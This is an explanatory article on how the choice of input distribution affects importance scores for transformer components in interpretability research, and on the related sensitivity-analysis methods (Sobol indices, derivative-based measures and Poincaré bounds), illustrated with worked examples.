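# How input distribution shapes which network components look important

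## What an importance score measures and where the inputs enter

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. They often begin by dividing the network into components and giving each an importance score, a number for how much it matters to some behaviour. They then study the components with the highest scores. To compute the scores, they must run the network on a set of inputs called the probe corpus, which might be a few hundred sentences built from a template or a sample of web text. The probe corpus represents a wider distribution of inputs, P. The inputs that users later send to the model follow a deployment distribution, Q. When P and Q differ, a component's score can differ between them even though the network's weights are the same.

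### Components and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. Its attention heads move information from one position to another. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

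Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that most later work uses. The vector at each position is a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token alone. Every head and every MLP layer takes the current sum as input, computes a vector from it and adds that vector back. If r is the residual stream on entering a layer, the layer makes two additions:

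r′ = r + Attn(LN(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(LN(r′))

Attn is the combined output of the layer's heads, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Each component's output stays in the sum unless a later component's output cancels it.

Here, a component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can read and replace: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. Learned features come from a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active elements at a time. The number of components to study depends heavily on which kind a researcher chooses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers combined, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

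The network's final output is also large, with one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, but a ranking needs a single number. A common choice is the logit difference. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", from a standard test known as indirect object identification, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most among the usual ones. The subtraction removes the effect of components that raise the logits of names in general, since they raise both logits. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit to it does so regardless of what the other components have added. Probabilities lack this property. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage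 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Below, Y(x) is the researcher's chosen scalar output on input x.

### How researchers score a component

A component affects Y directly, through the vector it adds, and indirectly, through later components whose input includes that vector. Researchers measure both effects by changing one activation, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and recording how much Y changes.

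Ablation is the oldest way to score a component's importance. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros. But zero has no special meaning in the network, and if a component's output is normally never near zero, zeroing it gives later layers a sum unlike any that arose in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs, which keeps its constant contribution and removes what varies between inputs.

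Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input, the donor. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the corresponding stored one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Researchers usually build such inputs in pairs, with a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs from it in a chosen way.

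Patching requires a separate run for every component, so the computation adds up quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradient approximations avoid the separate runs by estimating each patch's effect from how fast Y changes when the activation changes slightly. The best known of them, attribution patching, scores every component on a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass. It is accurate to the extent that the network responds linearly between the two activations.

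Circuit discovery uses importance scores to select a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a small subset of the network's components and connections that, on its own, performs a task nearly as well as the whole model or at least retains much of that ability. One algorithm, ACDC, starts from the whole network and repeatedly removes the connections whose patching has the least effect. Others use gradients to score all connections and keep the highest-scoring ones. Researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

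### One form for all the scores

These methods differ in cost and detail, but all of them compute or approximate a quantity of the same shape:

score(j; P) = E[ d( Y(x), Y(x; j ← a) ) ] / s

Here x is an input drawn from P, a is the value that replaces component j's activation, and Y(x; j ← a) is the output after the replacement. d measures the effect on that input, E averages it over the draws of x and a, and s sets the scale and is often 1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) likewise write the target of circuit discovery as an expected effect over a joint distribution of inputs and corrupted counterparts. The average over a finite dataset estimates this expected effect.

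The choice of d can change a component's score. Suppose that replacing a component's activation raises Y by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average signed change is 0, the average absolute change is 2 and the average squared change is 4. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of the signed average, but in their gradient estimate they take absolute values before averaging to keep opposite effects from cancelling.

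A distribution enters the formula through x, through a and through s.

The role of x is the easiest to see. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes scores computed on a single pair of sentences from "global" scores averaged over many variants of a task, and every global score depends on the mixture of variants. Suppose head A changes the logit difference by 4 on sentences with a repeated name and by 0 on all others, while head B changes it by 0.5 on every sentence. If half the probe corpus contains a repeated name, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. If one sentence in a hundred does, A scores 0.04 and B still scores 0.5. The ranking reverses because the proportion of sentences with a repeated name changes, even though each head's effect on each sentence is the same in both corpora.

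The replacement value *a* introduces its own distribution, which is easier to overlook. The following table draws on *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which puts the main options into one notation. Their own proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that least reduces the model's performance on the task.

| Method | Replacement value | What determines the value |
|---|---|---|
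| Zero ablation | Zero | No data |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation | A reference set, often the probe corpus |
| Resample ablation | The activation on another input, drawn independently | The distribution of donors, often P |
| Patching with paired prompts | The activation on the donor paired with x | The rule that builds the pairs |
| Optimal ablation | The constant with the lowest expected loss | The task distribution |

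Only zero ablation takes its replacement from outside the data. Mean ablation may use a second corpus, as in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where the average comes from a separate "patching dataset". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen distribution and preserve what is constant. A component that only detects that the text is English will score zero under either method if the reference set is all English, but may score highly if the set also contains Italian. Paired prompts let researchers choose what varies. For "The Colosseum is in", the donor "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, and the donor "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those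 that handle the language.

The direction of a patch matters for the same reason. Noising runs the clean prompt and inserts corrupted activations, while denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts clean ones. Switching between them swaps the distributions of x and the donors in the formula. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate a possible effect with a hypothetical circuit whose output is correct only if components A and B are both correct. Noising A breaks the output, so A looks important. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. If either component were enough for a correct output, A would look irrelevant under noising and important under denoising. Researchers have not settled on a convention. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies, and each differed from all the others in at least one choice of this kind.

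That leaves the scale, s. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) divides the average squared change in Y by twice the variance of Y across prompts. This normalisation comes from Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs. All components scored on one corpus share this denominator, so it changes their scores but not their order. An average squared change of 1 gives a score of 1 on a corpus where Y has variance 0.5, and a score of 0.1 where Y has variance 5. The choice of corpus can therefore affect which components pass a fixed threshold, and differences in scores between two corpora may partly reflect the variance of Y on each. Scaling each prompt's change before averaging can change the order, however. For example, dividing each change by that prompt's original logit difference gives great weight to prompts where the original difference was small.

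### Three meanings of "important"

The sentence "component j is important" can express at least three claims, and the same score gives them very different support.

The narrowest claim is that, on the probe corpus and with the chosen replacements, changing component j moved the output by a given amount on average. If the researcher computed the effects exactly by patching, rather than approximating them with gradients, this claim is arithmetic and requires no inference.

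A claim about a task extends further, to all the inputs on which the behaviour could arise. It is subject to sampling error, because the corpus is finite and effects vary between inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat an estimated score as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. More data from the same source will reduce this error but won't cover the kinds of input that the source leaves out. The clean prompts for indirect object identification come from 15 sentence templates, and even a million prompts from those templates would omit every other way of phrasing the sentence. "Important for the task" also tends to suggest "important for this task in particular", a claim that requires comparison with other tasks. Li and Subramani make this comparison by measuring how far accuracy on a task falls when they ablate that task's own circuit and when they ablate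 the circuits of five other tasks. If accuracy falls equally, the components may well matter, but there is no reason to tie them to that task.

The broadest claim describes the network on any input, and an average over a corpus cannot establish it alone. A component with a high average may have no effect on inputs the corpus lacks, and one with a low average may have a large effect on rare inputs, which is a problem if those are the inputs an auditor worries about. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching rests on distributions of prompts and supports no statement about behaviour outside them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. If changing an activation changes the refusal rate, the experiment shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions,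 but not that it would work on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round the refusal.

Someone who plans to monitor or remove a component in a working product needs a claim about Q, and seldom needs one about every possible input. But Q is partly unknown at the time of the analysis, and it shifts as users change what they ask for, so a ranking computed on P is useful only if it still holds under at least some change in the distribution.

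Once the weights and the rule for replacements are fixed, each component's effect on each input is fixed too. If one component has a larger effect than another on every input, it ranks higher under any choice of P. If each has the larger effect on some inputs, either can rank higher depending on the mixture of inputs, so their order in a published ranking depends on the probe corpus as well as the network. The remaining questions are how common such reversals are among real components, how large a change of distribution it takes to produce them, and whether a researcher who has only the probe corpus can predict them.

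### Global sensitivity analysis

Statisticians have studied this question for decades in another setting. Engineers, climate modellers and other environmental scientists build computer simulations with many uncertain inputs, and they want to know which inputs account for the uncertainty in the result. Global sensitivity analysis gives the inputs a probability distribution and measures each one's influence across all of it, whereas a local analysis varies them around a single point. The literature behind *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) includes work on crop models and on the reliability of engineered systems. Besides Sobol indices, the field uses derivative-based measures (DGSM), which average the squared slope of the output with respect to one input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) covers these. In both cases the distribution is part of the definition,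 so an index without a stated distribution has no meaning. Li and Janson describe the importance of components as strongly related to this older problem of the importance of variables. They also note that an engineer can often vary a simulation's inputs independently, while the activations inside a network all come from the same text and one often determines another exactly, which complicates applying the older methods to networks.

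## Measuring importance by variance: Sobol indices

When a function's inputs vary at random, a Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input, or from several acting together. These indices are the usual starting point in global sensitivity analysis. The review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) found no other measure of this kind in use in research on real options, the valuing of investments that a firm can delay, expand or abandon.

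The definitions below apply to any function Y = f(X1, …, Xk) of k independent variables.

### Main effects and interactions

Sobol indices rely on a way of writing f as a sum of simpler functions. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, trace this decomposition to Hoeffding's work of 1948 and note that Sobol′ reached it by a different route in 1969. For three variables it is

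f(X) = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f3(X3) + f12(X1, X2) + f13(X1, X3) + f23(X2, X3) + f123(X1, X2, X3)

The constant f0 is the average output. The main effect of X1, f1, is the output averaged over all the other variables with X1 held at a given value, minus f0. The interaction between X1 and X2, f12, is the output averaged over the remaining variables with both X1 and X2 held fixed, minus f0, f1 and f2. It is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. Larger sets follow the same pattern, and k variables give 2^k terms in all.

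Every term except f0 averages to zero over any one of its own variables. Because the variables are independent, it follows that no two terms are correlated. Take the product of f1 and f12 and average it over X2 while holding X1 still: f12 averages to zero, so the product does too. Variances of uncorrelated terms add, which gives

Var(Y) = V1 + V2 + V3 + V12 + V13 + V23 + V123

where V12 is the variance of f12, and so on. Each part of the output variance now belongs to exactly one set of variables.

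### The first-order index and the total index

The first-order index of X_j is the share of its main effect alone:

S_j = V_j / Var(Y) = Var( E[Y | X_j] ) / Var(Y)

The total index adds every interaction in which X_j takes part. With three variables, T1 is (V1 + V12 + V13 + V123) / Var(Y). In general,

T_j = E[ Var(Y | X_~j) ] / Var(Y)

where X_~j stands for all the variables except X_j. The numerator is the variance that remains in Y when all the other variables are known, averaged over their values. Both indices lie between 0 and 1, and T_j is never smaller than S_j. They are equal when X_j takes part in no interactions.

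Two further forms of the total index explain why it is useful. The first comes from redrawing one variable:

T_j = E[ ( f(X) − f(X with a new, independent draw of X_j) )² ] / ( 2 Var(Y) )

This holds because, with the other variables fixed, the two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so half their mean squared difference equals that distribution's variance. Averaging this variance over the other variables gives the numerator of T_j. For a network, this procedure is resample ablation with a squared effect, as long as it makes sense to redraw one activation independently of the others.

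The second form concerns predicting Y without X_j. The conditional average E[Y | X_~j] predicts Y with the smallest mean squared error of any function of the other variables. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, prove that this error divided by Var(Y) is exactly T_j. If T_j is 0.05, some function of the other variables predicts Y with a mean squared error of 5% of Var(Y).

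Analysts who want to drop a variable usually freeze it at a constant instead of computing that best function. Mean ablation does this to a component. Sobol′ (2001) proved in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* that the relative error from freezing X_j is never below T_j. If the analyst draws the constant at random from the distribution of X_j, the error averages 2T_j and stays below 3T_j at least half the time, though some constants can produce a much larger error.

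### A running example

The following function shows how far the two indices can differ:

f = a1 + 3·g·a2

Here a1 and a2 are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. The third variable, g, is a switch, independent of both, that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In a network, a1 might correspond to a component that affects the output on every input, and a2 to one whose effect is three times as large but only appears when the text has some feature, such as a repeated name. Let p = 0.01, so that one input in a hundred has the feature. The decomposition then has these terms:

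| Term | Function | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone | a1 | 1 | 0.917 |
| a2 alone | 0.03·a2 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| g alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 with g | 3·(g − 0.01)·a2 | 0.0891 | 0.082 |

All other interactions are zero, because a1 appears in f only in its own term. The output variance is 1.09. The total index of a1 is about 0.917, the same as its first-order index. The total index of a2 is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083, and that of g is 0.0891/1.09, or about 0.082.

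The first-order index of a2 is only a hundredth of its total index because the two indices average over the switch g differently. Through the term 3·g·a2, the output changes by 3 for each unit of a2 when the switch is on and by 0 when it is off. The switch is on with probability p = 0.01, so this slope averages 0.03, and the first-order index uses the square of that average, 0.0009. The total index uses the average of the squared slope, which is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The ratio of the two indices is therefore p. Almost all of the influence of a2 depends on g, and the decomposition counts that part as interaction.

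The total indices sum to about 1.08 because the variance from the interaction between a2 and g counts towards the total indices of both. Total indices therefore aren't separate shares of the variance, and the 8.3% for a2 and the 8.2% for g are mostly the same variance.

In the switch example, the error from freezing g also depends heavily on the constant chosen. Freezing g at 0 leaves f = a1, with a relative error of 0.083, almost the minimum possible under Sobol′'s theorem. Freezing it at 1 gives a relative error of 8.2, several times worse than always predicting the average.

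### Estimating the indices

Sobol′ thought the definition of the indices was fairly obvious. He thought the main breakthrough was the algorithm for estimating them, which uses only values of f and never computes the separate terms.

1. Draw two independent tables, A and B, each with N rows and k columns. Each row is one random draw of all k variables.
2. For each variable j, build a table C_j by copying A and replacing its column j with column j of B.
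3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of all the tables C_j.
4. To estimate T_j, average the squared difference between the output on each row of A and the output on the same row of C_j. Halve the result and divide it by the output variance.
5. To estimate S_j, multiply the output on each row of B by the difference between the outputs on the same rows of C_j and A. Average these products and divide by the output variance.

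Step 4 applies the redrawing formula, since A and C_j differ only in variable j. Step 5 works because matching rows of B and C_j share only the value of X_j, so any correlation between their outputs must come from that variable.

The procedure needs (k + 2)N runs for k variables. In a test with 20 variables, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* used N = 10,000 and repeated the calculation 20 times to estimate the error, which took 4.4 million runs. A model with 229,376 neurons, the smallest count that Li and Subramani report, would need about 229 million runs even with N = 1,000.

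The choice of estimator also matters. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, with varying input distributions and numbers of runs. Jansen's formula, used in step 4, was among the best at ranking the variables and at approximating the true values. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it because its estimates are never negative and are zero when the true index is zero. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that using two base tables worked better than using more.

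Whichever formula is used, the estimate is poor if too few rows contain the relevant inputs. In the running example, when j is a2, g has the same value on matching rows of A and C_j unless the switch is on, so only rows with the switch on contribute to the estimate for a2. With N = 100, there is a 37% chance that no row of A has the switch on, in which case the estimated total index of a2 is exactly zero. With N = 1,000, only about ten rows contribute, and the standard error is roughly 0.045 for an index of 0.083.

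Some newer methods avoid the special design and work from a single ordinary sample. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sort the runs by the value of X_j and pair each run with the next one in that order. The two runs in a pair have nearly the same X_j but unrelated values of everything else, so they can replace the matching rows of B and C_j. Re-sorting the same runs for each variable gives every first-order index from one sample. By contrast, with 99 variables and 1,000 runs in total, the exchanged-column design leaves a sample of only 10 for each index. Total indices are harder to get from a single sample, because the paired runs would have to agree on every variable except one, and close matches become rare as the number of variables grows. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) deals only with first-order indices, on the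 grounds that existing methods for total indices need far more samples.

### Ranking variables and discarding them

The first-order index S_j is the standard choice for factor prioritisation, which means deciding which variable to measure more precisely. Learning the true value of X_j would reduce the output variance by V_j on average, so the variable with the largest S_j is the best one to study first. The total index T_j is used for factor fixing, which means finding variables that can be frozen or dropped. If T_j is small, the other variables can reproduce the output closely. This may not hold when only S_j is small, because S_j leaves out interactions.

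Sobol′ warned against ranking by first-order indices when their sum is much less than 1. His example was two chemical elements that have little effect separately but combine into compounds with a large one. In the running example the first-order indices sum to 0.918, which is close to 1, but an analyst who dropped a2 because its first-order index is 0.0008 would still lose a hundred times that much variance. The same reasoning would also drop g, whose first-order index is exactly zero. Circuit discovery is mostly about finding what can be removed, so the total index suits it better, even though circuit discovery results often appear as rankings.

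Variables with small total indices may still matter when many are removed together. The total index of a set of variables is the share of variance from all terms that include at least one member. Hart and Gremaud note that, for independent variables, this is at most the sum of the members' total indices. The bound can be loose. For example, a2 and g together have a total index of 0.083, half the sum of their separate ones. The bound also weakens as the set grows. If an analyst discards a thousand variables with total indices of 0.001 each, the sum is 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible value of the set's total index.

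### What the indices take for granted

The variances add up because the variables are assumed to be independent. If the variables depend on one another, the terms of the decomposition overlap and some shares can be negative. This matters a great deal for activations that all come from the same text.

The output must also have a finite variance. A finite sample always has one, so a violation of this assumption shows up only as estimates that do not converge as the sample grows. Division by a quantity close to zero is a common cause, as in the previous section's example of the change in the logit difference divided by its original value.

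Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, point out that analysts usually don't know the input distribution and have to choose it from limited data. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied several methods to three environmental simulators. The methods mostly ranked the parameters alike, but the choice of range for each parameter was especially critical. In the running example, p is part of the input distribution, not of f, so the indices above hold only for p = 0.01.

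### Is variance the right summary?

The main objection to Sobol indices is that variance can be a poor summary of what people care about. An effect of size c that occurs with probability p contributes about c²p to the variance. At p = 0.01, a2's effect when the switch is on would have to be ten times as large as a1's to contribute as much variance. But outputs above 5 or below −5 occur about once in 900 draws, almost always with the switch on. Anyone trying to prevent extreme outputs should care about g and a2 first, yet the total indices rank a1 far above both.

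Owen and colleagues studied this problem after an aeronautics student asked how to find the variables that drive a function to its extremes. The simplest remedy they describe is to transform the output and then compute ordinary Sobol indices. In the running example, suppose the new output is 1 if |f| > 5 and 0 otherwise. The total indices become about 0.99 for g, 0.88 for a2 and 0.35 for a1, so the order reverses although neither f nor the distribution has changed. However, a threshold can create interactions that the original function lacks, and a transformation doesn't help if the output already takes only two values. Owen and colleagues therefore also developed indices based on third, fourth and higher moments. A third-moment index can be negative, which may mean that the variable matters more for very low outputs than for very high ones.

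Other researchers have made the opposite complaint, that Sobol indices give rare, large effects too much weight. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), the output had a heavy tail in one region of the model, and fixing a single input removed the tail. The Sobol index attributed nearly all the uncertainty to that input. None of the methods that compare whole distributions gave the same ranking. Because variance squares deviations, it gives rare, large effects more weight than an average of absolute changes would, but less than a measure focused on extremes would. Whether that is too much or too little depends on the purpose of the analysis.

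Sobol indices can also miss changes in the shape of the output distribution. This mainly affects the first-order index, which measures only changes in the mean output. In the running example, turning on the switch g raises the standard deviation of the output from 1 to about 3.2 but leaves its mean at 0, so g gets a first-order index of zero. Moment-independent measures avoid this by comparing the whole distribution of Y with its distribution when X_j is known. The Cramér–von Mises index, which Gamboa and colleagues estimate by the same sorting method, compares the two cumulative distribution functions. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, use optimal transport, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. With squared distance, their index splits into parts for changes in the mean, the variance and the remaining shape. For g,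 the mean part is zero and the variance part is about 0.02. *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026) applies an index of this type to maps of sulfate in groundwater to detect effects that variance would miss. Other measures use quantiles, as in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016), or entropy, as in *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024).

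Moment-independent measures can also miss important variables when applied to one variable at a time. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and Y is their product. Knowing X1 alone doesn't change the distribution of Y, which is still +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the same is true of X2. The Cramér–von Mises, optimal transport and first-order Sobol indices are therefore all zero for each variable. Only the total Sobol indices, which are 1 for both variables, show that neither can be dropped.

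## Measuring importance by derivatives, and the bound that links the two

When a function has many variables and its gradient is available, a derivative-based measure takes far less computation than the total Sobol index. The derivative-based measure describes how steeply the output responds to a variable, while the total Sobol index describes how much of the output's variance involves that variable. The Poincaré inequality converts the derivative-based measure into an upper bound on the total Sobol index.

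### The average squared slope

The derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) of X_j is the average, over the input distribution, of the squared partial derivative:

ν_j = E[ (∂f/∂x_j)² ]

Sobol′ and Gershman proposed the derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM), which is the average squared slope, in 1995. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. In the running example, f = a1 + 3·g·a2, a1 has a DGSM of 1 and a2 has a DGSM of 0.09, the average squared slope from the previous section.

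Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions*, point out that reverse-mode differentiation computes all the partial derivatives of an output with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of variables. The same method, called backpropagation, is used to train neural networks. Computing the derivatives at 1,000 sampled inputs therefore takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, even for the model whose neurons would take about 229 million runs with the Sobol procedure.

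An analyst without gradients has to estimate each derivative by changing one variable slightly at a time. With k variables, this takes k + 1 runs per sample, almost as many as the Sobol procedure. In its 20-variable test, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* used 210,000 runs for the DGSMs, while a single repetition of the Sobol calculation took 220,000. Any reduction in runs therefore has to come from using fewer samples. The paper cites earlier studies in which tens to hundreds of gradients were enough to identify the variables that have no influence.

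Rare inputs are also a problem for gradient-based measures. If a sample contains no input with the switch on, the estimated DGSM and total index of a2 are both zero. With 1,000 inputs, the DGSM divided by the output variance has a standard error of about 0.026, which is smaller than the Sobol estimate's 0.045 but still almost a third of the true value.

A DGSM also depends on the units of its variable. If an analyst switches a river's flow from cubic metres to litres per second, the derivative shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the DGSM by a factor of a million, while the total index stays the same. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) gives a more extreme case, f = X1 + X2, where both variables are standard normal. Each has a DGSM of 1 and a total index of 0.5. If each variable is instead described by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, the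 total indices are still 0.5, but the DGSMs become infinite because the derivative grows without limit as a percentile approaches 0 or 1. An analyst therefore can't compare the raw DGSMs of different variables without first correcting for how each variable is distributed.

### The Poincaré inequality

The correction comes from a fact about functions of one variable, which cannot vary much if they have little slope. For many distributions, a Poincaré inequality makes this exact:

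Var( h(X) ) ≤ C · E[ h′(X)² ]  for every smooth function h

The smallest C for which the bound holds is the distribution's Poincaré constant. Setting h(x) = x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, shows that C is at least the variance of X.

| Distribution of X | Variance | Poincaré constant C | C divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | σ² | σ² | 1 |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.167 | 0.173 | 1.04 |
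| Uniform on [a, b] | (b − a)²/12 | (b − a)²/π² | 1.22 |
| Exponential, rate λ | 1/λ² | 4/λ² | 4 |

For the normal distribution, straight lines have the largest variance for a given average squared slope. For the uniform distribution on [−1/2, 1/2], sin(πx) does, since it is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. In every row, C grows with the square of the variable's scale, which offsets the change in the DGSM, so C times the DGSM does not depend on the variable's units.

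### The bound and its proof

For independent variables, the total index satisfies

T_j ≤ C_j · ν_j / Var(Y)

where C_j is the Poincaré constant of X_j. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let r be the average of f over X_j with the other variables fixed, and let u = f − r. Then u contains every term of the Sobol decomposition that involves X_j, so its variance is T_j · Var(Y).
2. Since r does not depend on x_j, the functions u and f have the same partial derivative with respect to x_j.
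3. Fix all the other variables. What remains of u is a function of X_j alone with mean zero. By the Poincaré inequality, the average of u² over X_j is at most C_j times the average of (∂f/∂x_j)² over X_j. Because the variables are independent, X_j has the same distribution whatever values the others take, and the same C_j applies each time.
4. Average both sides over the other variables. The left side becomes T_j · Var(Y) and the right side becomes C_j · ν_j. Dividing by Var(Y) gives the bound.

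Sobol′ and Kucherenko proved the bound for uniform and normal variables in 2009. Lamboni, Iooss, Popelin and Gamboa extended it to a large class of continuous distributions in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. Their general formula for the constant in the bound uses only the density and the cumulative distribution function, but it often gives a larger value than necessary. Roustant and colleagues then showed how to compute the smallest constant by solving an eigenvalue problem. They solved it almost entirely by hand for triangular, truncated normal and truncated exponential distributions, and numerically for others.

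If f is linear in x_j, the bound equals the total index multiplied by the ratio in the last column of the table. In the running example, a1 and a2 are normal and f is linear in each, so their bounds equal their total indices, 1/1.09 and 0.09/1.09.

### Two tests of the bound

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* tried the bound on the Morris function, a standard test function with 20 variables, only the first ten of which have any real influence. The paper gave several variables non-uniform distributions and estimated the total indices separately for comparison.

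The function is linear in X1, which is uniform, and in X2, which is normal. X1 had a total index of 0.173 and a bound of 0.209, and X2 had 0.029 for both, so the ratios of bound to index are close to the 1.22 and 1 that the theory predicts. Among the ten variables without influence, the largest bound was 0.014. But the bounds were useless for X3 (index 0.165, bound 7.98) and X5 (index 0.055, bound 1.53), because no index can exceed 1.

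The paper attributes these two failures mainly to the exponential distribution of X3 and the Weibull distribution of X5, both of which can produce large values. The results for X7 suggest another cause. X3, X5 and X7 all enter the function through the same curve, which is steepest at zero and then flattens. X7 is uniform, yet its bound of 0.675 is almost ten times its total index of 0.069, so the shape of the curve must account for much of the excess.

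The second test used a simplified flood model, which uses eight independent inputs to calculate how far a river rises above a dyke. The raw DGSMs ranked these inputs badly, placing river flow seventh even though it has the highest total index. Flow ranges from 500 to 3,000 cubic metres per second, so a change of one cubic metre per second has very little effect on the overflow.

| Input | Total index | Rank by raw DGSM | Bound with the general constant | Bound with the smallest constant |
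|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.353 | 7 | 2.807 | 0.507 |
| Dyke height | 0.276 | 2 (tied) | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Downstream riverbed level | 0.186 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.194 |
| Friction coefficient | 0.139 | 5 | 1.244 | 0.188 |
| Bank level | 0.036 | 2 (tied) | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| Upstream riverbed level | 0.003 | 4 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| River width | 0.000 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| River length | 0.000 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

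Multiplying each DGSM by its constant moves river flow to the top. The fourth column contains the paper's own bounds, except for the friction coefficient. Roustant and colleagues corrected that bound from 0.198 to 1.244 because the calculation had left out a factor of 2π. The last column uses the same DGSMs with the smallest constants, which Roustant and colleagues computed. They found that these bounds rank the inputs in the same order as the total indices. With a threshold of 5% of the variance, they could also dismiss the bank level, whose looser bound of 0.105 was above the threshold.

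The raw ranking can mislead even when variables share the same units. Dyke height and bank level are both in metres, and the model subtracts both, so their DGSMs are identical. Yet the total index of dyke height is almost eight times that of bank level, because dyke height varies uniformly over two metres while bank level has a triangular distribution over one. The DGSM measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the variable, and the constant C accounts for how much the variable changes.

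### What a small or large bound proves

If the bound for a variable is small, the variable is unimportant, because its total index cannot exceed the bound. Analysts can therefore use the bound for screening, which means finding variables they can ignore.

Roustant and colleagues screened a more realistic model of the river Vienne with 37 inputs. An earlier analysis of it had found bounds close to zero for 32 of them. Using the smallest constants lowered the bound for one of the other five from 0.116 to 0.017, so they could discard that input too. The bounds are estimated from samples, so they carry some error. One estimated bound (0.288) was lower than the estimated total index (0.293), which the theorem shows is impossible for the exact values.

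A large bound doesn't imply a large variance, because a function can be very steep without varying much. Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1] and f is 0 up to 0.495, rises linearly to 1 at 0.505, and stays at 1 after that. The slope is 100 on 1% of the inputs, so the DGSM is 100 and C·ν is about 10, but the variance is only about 0.25. If the rise took place over a tenth of that distance, the DGSM would be ten times larger and the variance would hardly change.

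For the same reason, ranking inputs by their bounds may give a different order from ranking them by total index. In the Morris test, X9 had the largest total index, 0.192, but its bound of 0.230 was far below X3's bound of 7.98. In the flood test, the bounds with the general constants ranked the friction coefficient second, although it is fourth by total index. Using the smallest constants corrected this, but it will not always do so, since f may still be much more curved in one variable than in another.

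The terms in the inequality, C_j, ν_j, T_j and Var(Y), all refer to a single input distribution and can change when that distribution changes. On a corpus where the switch g is never on, the DGSM of a2 is zero. The bound correctly shows that a2 does not matter on that corpus, but it gives no information about a corpus where the switch is sometimes on.

### Distributions with gaps

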